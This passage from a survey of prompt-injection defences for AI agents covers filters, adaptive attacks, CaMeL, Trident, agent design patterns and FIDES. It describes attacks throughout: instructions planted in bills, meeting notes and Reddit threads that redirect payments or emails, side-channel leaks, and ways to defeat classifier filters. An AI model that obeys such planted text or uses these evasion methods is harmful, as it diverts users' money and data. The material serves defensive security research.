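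PIGuard's classification was arguably correct. The bill was fraudulent only if the supplier didn't really use the account it listed, and a classifier couldn't determine that from the text. A stricter threshold wouldn't solve this, because a classifier that deleted payment details from fraudulent bills would also delete them from genuine ones. Action-open requests are even harder to filter, because the user has told the agent to take instructions from a document. Even an undisguised instruction may therefore be legitimate, and a planted item on a to-do list may differ from a real one only in who wrote it.

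Developers could retrain a classifier on the texts that got through. Ma and colleagues think this is worthwhile, but point out that an attacker can then run the same procedure against the retrained classifier. They doubt that any defence based on content can keep attackers out this way, since the attacker can always adapt to the latest version.

On the three main models, attacks on Progent, DRIFT and ROPE succeeded in at most 11% of cases for each kind of request. The exception was on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, where AutoDojo beat Progent in 5 of the 24 action-open cases. Progent and DRIFT do well on action-open requests partly because, when the user hasn't named an action, they often give the agent only tools that read data. That blocks the attacker's payment, and presumably also some of the user's own tasks.

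### An attacker with full knowledge and large resources

AutoDojo's attacker has few resources and little information. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether a defence can be broken at all. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power who may know how the defence works. In some tests the attacker could also see the model's weights or a detector's confidence scores, and in others only the final output. They used four kinds of attack (gradient-based, reinforcement learning, search-based and human red-teaming) and chose the ones they thought most likely to work against each defence. The human red-teaming was an online competition with more than 500 participants.

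Some of the twelve defences tested address jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user rather than a third party. Two rely on a hidden test. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON treats the call as coming from the data rather than from the user.

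| Kind of defence | Defence | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO (jailbreaks) | 96% to 98% |
| Training | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Classifier | ProtectAI, PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor | over 90% |
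| Classifier | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| Hidden test | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for spotlighting and sandwiching on the same attacks, but their own attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. On a subset of the scenarios, the search-based attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario.

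A successful attack here means that someone with time, skill and feedback found a text that worked, so the success rates don't measure the chance that a given malicious email gets through. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure, so they warn against using the figures to rank defences. Ma and colleagues note that none of the twelve is a system-level defence of the kind that held up best against AutoDojo. The study gives strong evidence about defences that rely on recognising or resisting bad text, but very little about systems that restrict actions.

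Attacks on PIGuard succeeded 28% of the time in Ma and colleagues' study and 71% of the time in Nasr's. Nasr's attacker could see the detector's scores, but that doesn't explain the gap by itself. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker similar information, including the reason each attempt failed, its success rate fell to 23.4%, because the model writing the attacks concentrated on passing the filter and produced texts that had less effect on the agent. The studies also differed in the attacker's budget, the use of human feedback and the target models.

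Better attacks have been available for some time. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 14 used automated optimisation, while defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on handwritten templates. Nasr and colleagues conclude, as Anderson's panel did about tiger teams, that failing to break a defence doesn't prove it robust. They add that the failure is informative only if the evaluators tried hard. They recommend that researchers spend time attacking their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to attack them too.

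### How often current models give way

Model developers now publish some figures of their own, which depend heavily on the number of attempts. In tests by the security firm Gray Swan, a single very strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Rival models in late 2025 had rates as high as 92%.

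If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would give 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for a hundred. The measured rates rise more slowly, so the attempts were not independent. Probably attacks succeed quickly on some targets and almost never on others, or later attempts resemble earlier ones that failed. Either way, the rate for one attempt greatly understates the risk from an attacker who can send many emails.

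The agent's environment matters just as much. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Given 200 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

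Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is far more resistant. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on the model as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a general test by Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. These are Anthropic's figures for its own model, and the company has since released newer models, most recently those in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

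Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, it would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers also choose their scenarios rather than sampling them at random. Comparing figures from different tests is risky too. Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 5.5% after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's general test, yet VentureBeat reports 7.03% for single attempts on the same model in a coding environment, where Gray Swan's adaptive tool made the attacks. Safeguards reduced the coding figure to 2.09%.

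In tests from 2025, a persistent attacker beat even the best model more often than not. That is no longer true of at least one model on some tests, but the newer results do not establish a success rate that no attacker could exceed. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Developers and governments still invite people to find failures. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one large public competition in a paper co-written by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for testing AI.

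### A cryptographic limit on prompt filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no efficient filter can catch every harmful prompt. Experiments couldn't settle this, because someone might still build a better filter. The proof concerns harmful prompts in general, so the attacker is the person typing the prompt.

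Suppose a program G generates harmless prompts, with enough variety that many different prompts are likely. The theorem states that for any such G there is a model M′ and a second generator G′, about as fast as G, whose prompts can make M′ produce harmful output. Yet no filter F that runs much faster than M′ can tell the two sources apart. In symbols,

Pr[F accepts a prompt from G] − Pr[F accepts a prompt from G′] ≈ 0.

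A usable filter must accept nearly all the harmless prompts from G, so it will also accept nearly all the prompts from G′.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a fixed amount of computing time to solve. In their construction, solving it means computing

x^(2^t) mod N,

where N is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to square the number t times in sequence, and extra computers don't help. Ball and colleagues encode a puzzle containing the harmful instruction in the random choices that produce an ordinary-looking prompt. M′ can recover those choices, solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter with too little time to solve it has only an ordinary-looking prompt to judge.

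The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter is considerably faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights or architecture when in use. Ball and colleagues defend the speed assumption by asking why anyone would keep an untrusted model if they had an equally capable trusted filter. They also prove versions that hold against any filter running in polynomial time (the usual standard for efficient computation), but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts within a permitted class of edits instead of rejecting them.

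The strongest reason to doubt the theorem's practical relevance is that M′ is an artificial model, built to solve hidden puzzles. The theorem doesn't show that any model in use behaves this way. Ball and colleagues concede that M′ may look contrived, but reply that weaknesses that seemed artificial have often led to real attacks later, citing the theft of over 60 million dollars through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't indicate how often an ordinary filter will fail. The theorem rules out a fast external filter that works for every model.

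Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for filters on a model's output, but only where harm is difficult to recognise, as in a business plan with subtly discriminatory consequences. They observe that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. For example, a payment whose recipient field came from an untrusted file is easy to judge if the system has kept track of where the field came from.

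### The case for filters

Filters are still useful because they work even with a model whose vendor keeps the weights private, and they need no written policy. CaMeL needs detailed policies for each set of tools, which is why Ma and colleagues did not run it on AgentDyn. Filters also take little computation. Wang and colleagues found text-level defences efficient but unreliable against sophisticated attacks, while some defences that control execution used up to three times as much computation as the baseline.

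Many attackers will also be less persistent than the ones in these studies. Someone who copies a known injection into a thousand web pages is using a fixed attack, and PIGuard stopped every fixed attack in AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues broke all the filters they tested, but still call filters a "useful—but limited" part of a wider defence. They add that their attacks also got past combinations of filters.

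Safeguards around a model can also help against adaptive attackers. Anthropic tested its Chrome browser extension against an attacker that combined many known techniques. Compared with no safeguards, the improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% on Claude Opus 4.5 and from 13.8% to 1.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave the attacker 100 attempts in each environment but calculated the rates over individual attacks, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds in a given environment could be higher.

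Filters can also act when there is no tool call to check. For example, if a user asks only for a summary of a supplier's letter, a filter can remove a planted instruction before the summariser reads the letter.

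## CaMeL: planning before any untrusted data is read

An agent protected by a filter still has one model that both reads untrusted text and decides what to do next. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting these jobs between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the steps and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted data, and has no tools. Willison assumed that the quarantined model might "go rogue at any moment", so the design doesn't depend on recognising malicious text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) built on this idea with CaMeL, a system that closes a gap in Willison's proposal.

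### Two models and the gap between them

Willison's design has a third part, the controller, which is an ordinary program. Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it in a variable. It then tells the controller to have the quarantined model summarize that variable and to store the summary in a second variable, which the controller is told to show to the user. The privileged model handles only the names of the variables, so text in the email can't add a step to its plan. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model chooses from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

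Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use, and one bug that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that Willison's design protects the control flow (which steps run, and in what order) but not the data flow (the values that pass from step to step). In the bill example, the privileged model can order a payment to "the account number in variable 2" without reading the bill. The supplier's text can't add a second payment, but it still determines where the first one goes. Willison (2025) accepted that this was a flaw in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

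### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL's planner, the privileged model, receives the user's request but nothing from files, mail or the web. It writes a complete program for the task in a restricted version of Python that excludes constructs such as open-ended loops. Debenedetti and colleagues chose Python because language models already write it well.

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program one operation at a time and makes the tool calls. The program calls the quarantined model as a function, giving it a question, some data and the type its answer must have, such as an email address or a date. The type prevents the model from returning a paragraph of instructions in place of an address, but the address can still be wrong. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), which applies the two-model pattern to web browsing, assumes that an attacker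 can make the quarantined model return any answer of the right type. It is sensible to assume the same for CaMeL.

Every value carries a label, which CaMeL calls a capability. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, the label records the value's sources and its permitted readers, so it covers both integrity and confidentiality. The interpreter also keeps track of which values it computed from which others. If it computes c from a and b, Denning's rule for combining labels gives

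sources(c) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b).

The result has every source that either input had, and only people who may read both inputs may read it.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels. The function returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. This decision involves no model, so the interpreter and the policies act as a reference monitor.

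The split may also help with privacy. Reading a document is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine. The company that hosts the planner would then never receive the contents of the user's files.

### Sending Bob a document

Debenedetti and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. In simplified form, the planner might write this program:

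```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes, Text)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes, EmailAddress)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Now suppose that an attacker has added text to the notes that leads the quarantined model to return the wrong address.

| Value | Sources | Without an injection | With an injection |
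|---|---|---|---|
| `notes` | the notes file | the real notes | the notes plus the attacker's text |
| `name` | the notes file | the document Bob wanted | the same document |
| `address` | the notes file | Bob's address | the attacker's address |
| `document` | the user's drive, the notes file | the right document | the right document |

The program is the same in both runs. If the system had two models but no labels, the last line would send the document to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter checks the policy before sending anything. Under Willison's version of the policy, it asks the user before sending an email unless the recipient is trusted.

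The sources are also the same in both runs, so a policy based only on the address's source would block the honest email along with the malicious one. To tell them apart, the policy needs a fact the attacker can't alter, such as the user's contact list or the document's permitted readers. If Bob already has access to the document, a policy can allow it to be sent to him and block sending it anywhere else. If he doesn't, the user has to endorse the address by confirming it.

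The document's name also comes from the notes, so an injection could leave Bob's address alone and name a salary file instead. A policy that checks only the recipient would allow this, but one that also checks whether the recipient is allowed to read the document would block it, unless Bob has access to the salary file.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved both the weakness and the repair for small formal models of such agents, and checked the proofs by computer. Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is secure if any secret the attacker can learn from it could also be learned from the reference agent. The two-model agent without labels fails this test. With labels like CaMeL's, it passes against every attack in the formal model,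 provided the attacker can't see the agent's requests. However, the labelled agent in Dongol's example also refuses to send the honest reply, so it doesn't complete the task.

### Results on AgentDojo

Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. The undefended agent completed 84%. They also report that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

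The seven-point gap is much smaller than the gap in most other tests. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, quote CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o beside their own measurement of the undefended agent. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a rival system, ran CaMeL on two more models with the policies its developers wrote for AgentDojo. The table gives utility in per cent.

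| Reported by | Model | Setting | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narisetty and colleagues | o3 | under attack | 84 | 77 |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | GPT-4o | no attack | 83.0 | 53.6 |
| *Trident* | GPT-4.1 | no attack | 82.5 | 42.3 |
| *Trident* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no attack | 86.6 | 46.4 |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL in any of these tests. *SecureClaw* (2026), which adapted the released code, also reported no successes in 629 attacks, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks. AutoDojo's adaptive attacks rarely succeeded against CaMeL. Several teams using different models have now found similarly strong security, but they have not reproduced the 77% task completion rate. Some of the variation in completion rates must come from the planner, since writing a correct program in advance is harder than deciding one step at a time. Policies also affect completion.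 In *Trident*'s tests a denial ended the run, so CaMeL failed the task whenever a policy blocked a legitimate call.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how vulnerable the undefended model is. In *Trident*'s tests, none of AgentDojo's fixed attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 even without a defence. CaMeL therefore reduced utility by 40 points with no measurable gain in security, although it would still offer a guarantee against attacks nobody had tried. On a harder benchmark, where the injections are inside content the task depends on, attacks on the undefended Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 12.9% of the time.

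Bhagwatkar and colleagues question whether a defense needs to be as complex as CaMeL. They put a model between the tools and the agent to remove suspicious instructions from each tool result. On GPT-4o, this stopped every attack in AgentDojo and kept utility at 74.1%, about 20 points above CaMeL. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves criticize the attacks in such benchmarks as weak. DataFilter, a similar defense, did much worse against AutoDojo than against a fixed attack.

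The cost also varies. *Trident* found that CaMeL nearly tripled the price of an AgentDojo run on GPT-4.1, from 1.2 to 3.4 cents, in line with the published token counts, but raised it by less than half on Sonnet 4.5, from 5.3 to 7.6 cents. The increase is much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 such tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that input tokens rose by about two thirds and output tokens rose from 13,120 to 456,105. The planner writes the program without access to the screen, so the program has to handle every window and message that might appear.

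### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo suits a system that plans ahead. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) judged in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing data. Even "pay the bill" can be planned in advance, because the agent will read a file and then send money whatever the file contains.

AgentDyn tests the opposite case. Its 60 tasks involve shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday chores, and its 560 attack cases pair these with attackers' tasks. Tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the agent has about 33 tools instead of 20. Every task contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions can't finish.

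In the main comparison, CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60.0% and Llama 3.3 70B 10.0%. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that means little because it completed no tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to CaMeL's fixed program, which can't add a login step when it reaches an unexpected login page.

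A score of zero on a benchmark made up entirely of such tasks doesn't show how CaMeL would do on ordinary work. Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask for confirmation, which rules out a remedy that CaMeL relies on. Hao Li, the first author, also helped create DRIFT, which had the highest utility on AgentDyn among the systems that restrict an agent's actions (30.0% to 36.7% on the three stronger models). But *Trident* independently found nearly the same weakness. On *Trident*'s benchmark of 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to untrusted content, CaMeL completed 7.4% with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

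*Trident*'s answer is to let the planner learn a little from untrusted data and to measure how much. One model plans, a second reads untrusted data, and a third writes the task's policies from trusted inputs alone. The planner may put questions to the reading model if the possible answers form a fixed, finite set, such as yes or no. A reference monitor charges each answer to a budget of β bits, and charges signals such as a refused call to a second budget of σ bits. With everything else held fixed, an attacker can then bring about at most

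2^(β+σ)

different runs, because each bit at most doubles the number of possibilities. If both budgets are zero, every attacker's text leads to the same run, which is noninterference for the plan.

Under attack, *Trident* completed 54% to 74% of the tasks in its benchmark, depending on the model. The bound is loose, since a typical run used 19 to 26 bits of the first budget and 5 to 10 of the second, and 24 bits already allow about 17 million different runs. The budgets never stopped anything in the main tests, and the paper credits the results to the policies, the user's review and the separation of the models. No attack in the benchmark succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, while 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything.

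### Narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should accept some loss of utility by building agents for particular applications and deliberately limiting their abilities. They think a general-purpose agent built on current language models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Three of CaMeL's developers co-wrote the paper, so this is partly their own view of where CaMeL should be used.

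The paper describes six patterns, and CaMeL is its example of the fifth.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | The contents of those calls |
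| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | How the system treats the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles untrusted text only as named variables | The values in the variables |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The values that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The first step, which still uses the prompt |

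The last pattern is for attacks in the user's own prompt, as when a customer tries to talk a sales chatbot into a discount.

The right choice depends on the assistant's job. An assistant that sorts files could use a separate, isolated model for each file and have it return only a category. A malicious file could then end up in the wrong folder but couldn't affect any other file. For an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that planning in advance would seldom reduce utility, since the choice and order of actions shouldn't depend on what strangers write. This seems too optimistic for assistants with broader duties, given AgentDyn's tasks, in which a website may ask for a code that arrives by email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns because no single one is likely to be enough.

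### Leaks that labels miss

CaMeL's labels follow values, but an outsider can also learn something from whether a step runs, or how often. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a response from the security firm SentinelAI, gives the example of a loop that fetches a harmless web page n times, where n is a secret number. Each request passes the policy because it contains nothing secret, but whoever runs the web server can count the requests and learn the number. This leak is an implicit flow in Denning's sense.

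Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two such side channels against their own system, according to Narisetty and colleagues. One used an indirect dependency of this sort. In the other, the attacker caused an error, and whether the program stopped revealed something about the data. Their implementation mitigates a third channel, the time that steps take. Dongol similarly proves that an agent with CaMeL-style labels leaks if its plan branches on an answer from the quarantined model.

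The classical remedy is to treat everything inside a loop or branch as dependent on its condition. Tallam and Miller propose that CaMeL do this automatically whenever a secret controls a loop, and then either block any call that changes something or ask the user before making it. They also suggest limiting the number of repetitions and combining many requests into one. These measures close leaks but also stop harmless programs. The remedy is even less suitable for an agent that replans because, as *Trident* explains, such an agent's branches never end. Every later step would inherit the label of everything the agent had read, and the task would soon stall.

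### Policies and approvals

Debenedetti and colleagues write that prompt injection is "not fully solved", and that an important reason is that someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. This work gets harder as the number of tools grows. Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of programming interfaces to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules, and recommend writing the rules in a shared language so that auditors can check them in one place.

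A complete set of correct rules may still permit harm. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, points out that flows that are each allowed can be dangerous in combination. For example, five payments may each be below a limit but together exceed it. CaMeL checks one call at a time, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that policies that check single calls can't naturally express a requirement about a whole run, such as requiring the agent to close every incident ticket before it finishes.

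When a policy blocks a legitimate call, the user has to approve it. Willison warned in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and the CaMeL paper also names user fatigue as a problem. On *Trident*'s benchmark, the system produced about one approval request per attacked run, but only 5.7% to 8.8% of these requests showed the attacker's call. A user would see 10 to 17 harmless requests for each dangerous one, and far more in ordinary use, when most documents contain no attack.

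Tallam and Miller propose three levels of checks to reduce the number of questions users face. Reading open data would need only a basic check, changes within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if untrusted data was involved, and irreversible actions such as bank transfers would need strong approval. This would help, but it wouldn't make people read the questions more carefully. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that even a vigilant user can miss an attack, for instance when a drafted email carries private data in invisible characters.

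### False text in an answer

Some harm requires no forbidden action. If the user asks for a summary of a supplier's letter, the supplier's words are supposed to reach the user. A false statement in the letter has the same sources and readers as a true one, so no rule about data flows can block one and allow the other. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such attacks from its goals.

The same problem affects messages the assistant sends. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to email the day's schedule to their boss. If the assistant makes its plan before reading the calendar, text in a calendar entry can't change the recipient or add another email, but it can change the email's contents.

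Planted text can easily end up in the reports that AI research assistants write. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested three systems that search the web and write reports. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, which typically had about 1,000 words. The added text was at most 3.9% of everything the systems retrieved. When a system retrieved the altered text, the planted material appeared in 52.5% of reports by Co-STORM, 40.6% by STORM and 29.7% by OmniThink. None of the three filtered the content of the pages they retrieved. A fixed plan to search, summarise and display the result would not have helped, because the systems did what the user asked.

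A system can limit how far a false statement spreads. For a shopping assistant that summarises product reviews, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a separate model read each review and report only on fixed points such as price and ease of use. Ordinary code then adds up the results. A dishonest review can still praise its own product, but it can't change how the assistant treats other reviews. The same approach works for ranking job applicants, although a CV can still trick the model reading it into reporting too many years of experience. The paper suggests showing users which passage each claim came from so they can check it.

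Tallam and Miller also propose scanning each answer for suspicious links, planted commands and contradictions with the task before the user sees it. This brings back a filter at the end of the pipeline, which could catch a command more easily than a plausible falsehood.

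## FIDES: security labels that travel with data

A CaMeL agent fixes its whole program before it reads anything, so it can't react to what a document contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the ordinary loop, in which the model chooses one tool call, sees the result and then chooses the next. FIDES labels everything that enters the model's context and checks the labels before each call. The agent may read a stranger's email, but it can then no longer make certain calls, so much of the design is meant to let the agent do its work without reading the email directly.

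### How the context gets its label

Every message, tool result and tool argument has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which is public, secret or a list of permitted readers. The context takes the most restrictive combination of everything in it. If ⊔ stands for Denning's least upper bound, then

label(context) = label(m₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(mₙ)

for messages m₁ to mₙ. One untrusted message makes the whole context untrusted, since T ⊔ U = U. Lists of readers combine by intersection, as in CaMeL. The model's next output, including any tool call, takes the label of the whole context, because nobody can tell exactly which parts of it the model used.

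Before the harness runs a call, a policy engine written in ordinary code compares the labels with the rules for that tool. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to make the call and all its arguments are trusted. The other allows data to leave only if everyone who will receive it may read it:

recipients ⊆ readers(data).

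The second policy limits where the data can go, though it doesn't stop an injection from steering the agent. For sending email, FIDES combines the two policies. It allows the call if the recipients may read the data, or if the agent decided to send it in a trusted context, on the assumption that the user then meant to share it. Security researchers call this robust declassification, which lets a user, but not untrusted text, widen the set of readers.

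### Keeping the context clean

On their own, these rules make an agent much less useful. When Costa and colleagues added labels and checks to a plain GPT-4o agent, its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on AgentDojo's banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on the Slack tasks. Once the agent had read a single untrusted file or message, the policy blocked most of the actions it tried next.

FIDES avoids much of this by hiding data. When a tool result arrives, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the context. It moves any field with a more restrictive label into a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. In an inbox, the planner might see the dates but only a name such as `#read_emails_0.subject` in place of a subject line. FIDES hides only the fields that would change the context's label, whereas Willison's two-model pattern hides entire tool results.

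As in Willison's design, the planner can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or have a quarantined model summarise the contents into another variable. If the user asks to forward the latest emails to a colleague, the decision to send is then trusted even though the message isn't. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner can ask the quarantined model a question whose answer must be yes or no, and then reveal only that answer to itself. Constrained decoding, which limits the tokens a model may produce to those that fit a given format, enforces the restriction. FIDES adds the answer's type to its label and orders the types by how much information they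 can carry:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted free text, because one bit is unlikely to convey an instruction. *Trident*'s bit budget rests on the same reasoning, but FIDES doesn't keep a running total, so combining ten yes/no labels gives another yes/no label even though the planner has received ten bits.

One bit can also be enough for an attack. In one of AgentDojo's travel tasks, the user wants a hotel booked if its rating is above 4, so a yes-or-no answer decides whether the booking happens. *APPA* (2026), which builds a different monitor for labelled agents, argues that fitting the required format doesn't make a value trustworthy, and that someone has to endorse it by explicitly deciding to trust it.

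If none of this is enough, the planner can reveal a variable's full contents. The context then takes on the variable's label, and the agent loses access to tools that require a trusted context.

### What FIDES guarantees

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues aim at a property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect of an agent's steps on the stored data. For any two starting states d₁ and d₂ that agree on everything public, explicit secrecy requires that

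g(d₁) and g(d₂) also agree on everything public.

Once the agent's steps are fixed, changing a secret can't change anything public. The definition doesn't cover how the agent chose those steps, so it permits implicit flows, such as a web search that the agent makes only when a confidential report shows a loss. The formal model also treats the language model as deterministic and ignores timing. The paper states the definitions and one lemma but doesn't include a proof that the labelled loop satisfies the definitions.

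Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as too restrictive. They say it would essentially bar the agent from using any tool that might write public data once any tool had read a secret. Explicit secrecy is a weaker standard, but web browsers and Android privacy tools have used it.

For integrity, the policy check guarantees that a tool requiring a trusted context won't run after the context has taken in data labelled untrusted. This guarantee is also weaker than noninterference. In one run printed in the paper, the user asks the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The planner receives variables in place of every channel name and message, but it can still count the messages, and it picks the empty channel. Anyone who can post in those channels could change the counts and therefore the choice, even though the context stays trusted throughout. That influence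 is probably harmless here, and the task requires it, but it shows that hiding all the untrusted text doesn't remove all untrusted influence.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues used one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, in which the planted text names the tools the attacker wants the agent to call. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the plain agent and 21 against FIDES. An existing defence that asks the model to discard unneeded tools at the start let through 20. With policy checks on, none succeeded against any of the labelled agents.

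That zero comes after some corrections by hand. AgentDojo's program counted three successes against FIDES, and more against the other labelled agents. Some of these were calls that the policy had blocked. Others were actions that the policy allowed, such as creating a calendar event with no participants. In a third group, the planted text made the agent recommend a place to the user. That is a real manipulation, but FIDES, like CaMeL, doesn't try to prevent false or slanted text in an answer.

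The loss of utility depends heavily on the model. The table shows average percentage completion rates for the four settings with no attack.

| Agent | Policy checks | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | off | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| Plain, with labels | on | 41.9 | 44.4 |
| FIDES | off | 60.6 | 77.6 |
| FIDES | on | 50.0 | 60.8 |

With its checks on, FIDES has a completion rate about 23 points lower than the undefended agent's. The paper highlights a loss of only 6.3 points with o1, but that figure is for FIDES with its checks off. A better model can't recover all of the 23-point loss, because some tasks can't be completed under the policies. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The paper classifies about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as having no single sequence of calls and final reply that would work regardless of the data.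 Li and colleagues count only 6 tasks that need a change of plan, so the benchmark's apparent difficulty depends on the definitions used.

The set-up favoured FIDES in two ways. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The experiment therefore tests enforcement when the labels are right, not whether a company could get them right. The payment policy was also looser than the basic one, because it checked the decision to pay but ignored the labels of the arguments. As in Willison's two-model design, a trusted decision to pay a bill could therefore use a fraudster's account number, passed along in a variable. FIDES can also require trusted arguments, but the user would then have to endorse honest bills. The zero is good evidence that FIDES stops planted commands, but weak evidence that it stops the fraudulent bills that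 AutoDojo produced. Costa and colleagues did not test constrained output, since most AgentDojo tasks don't need it.

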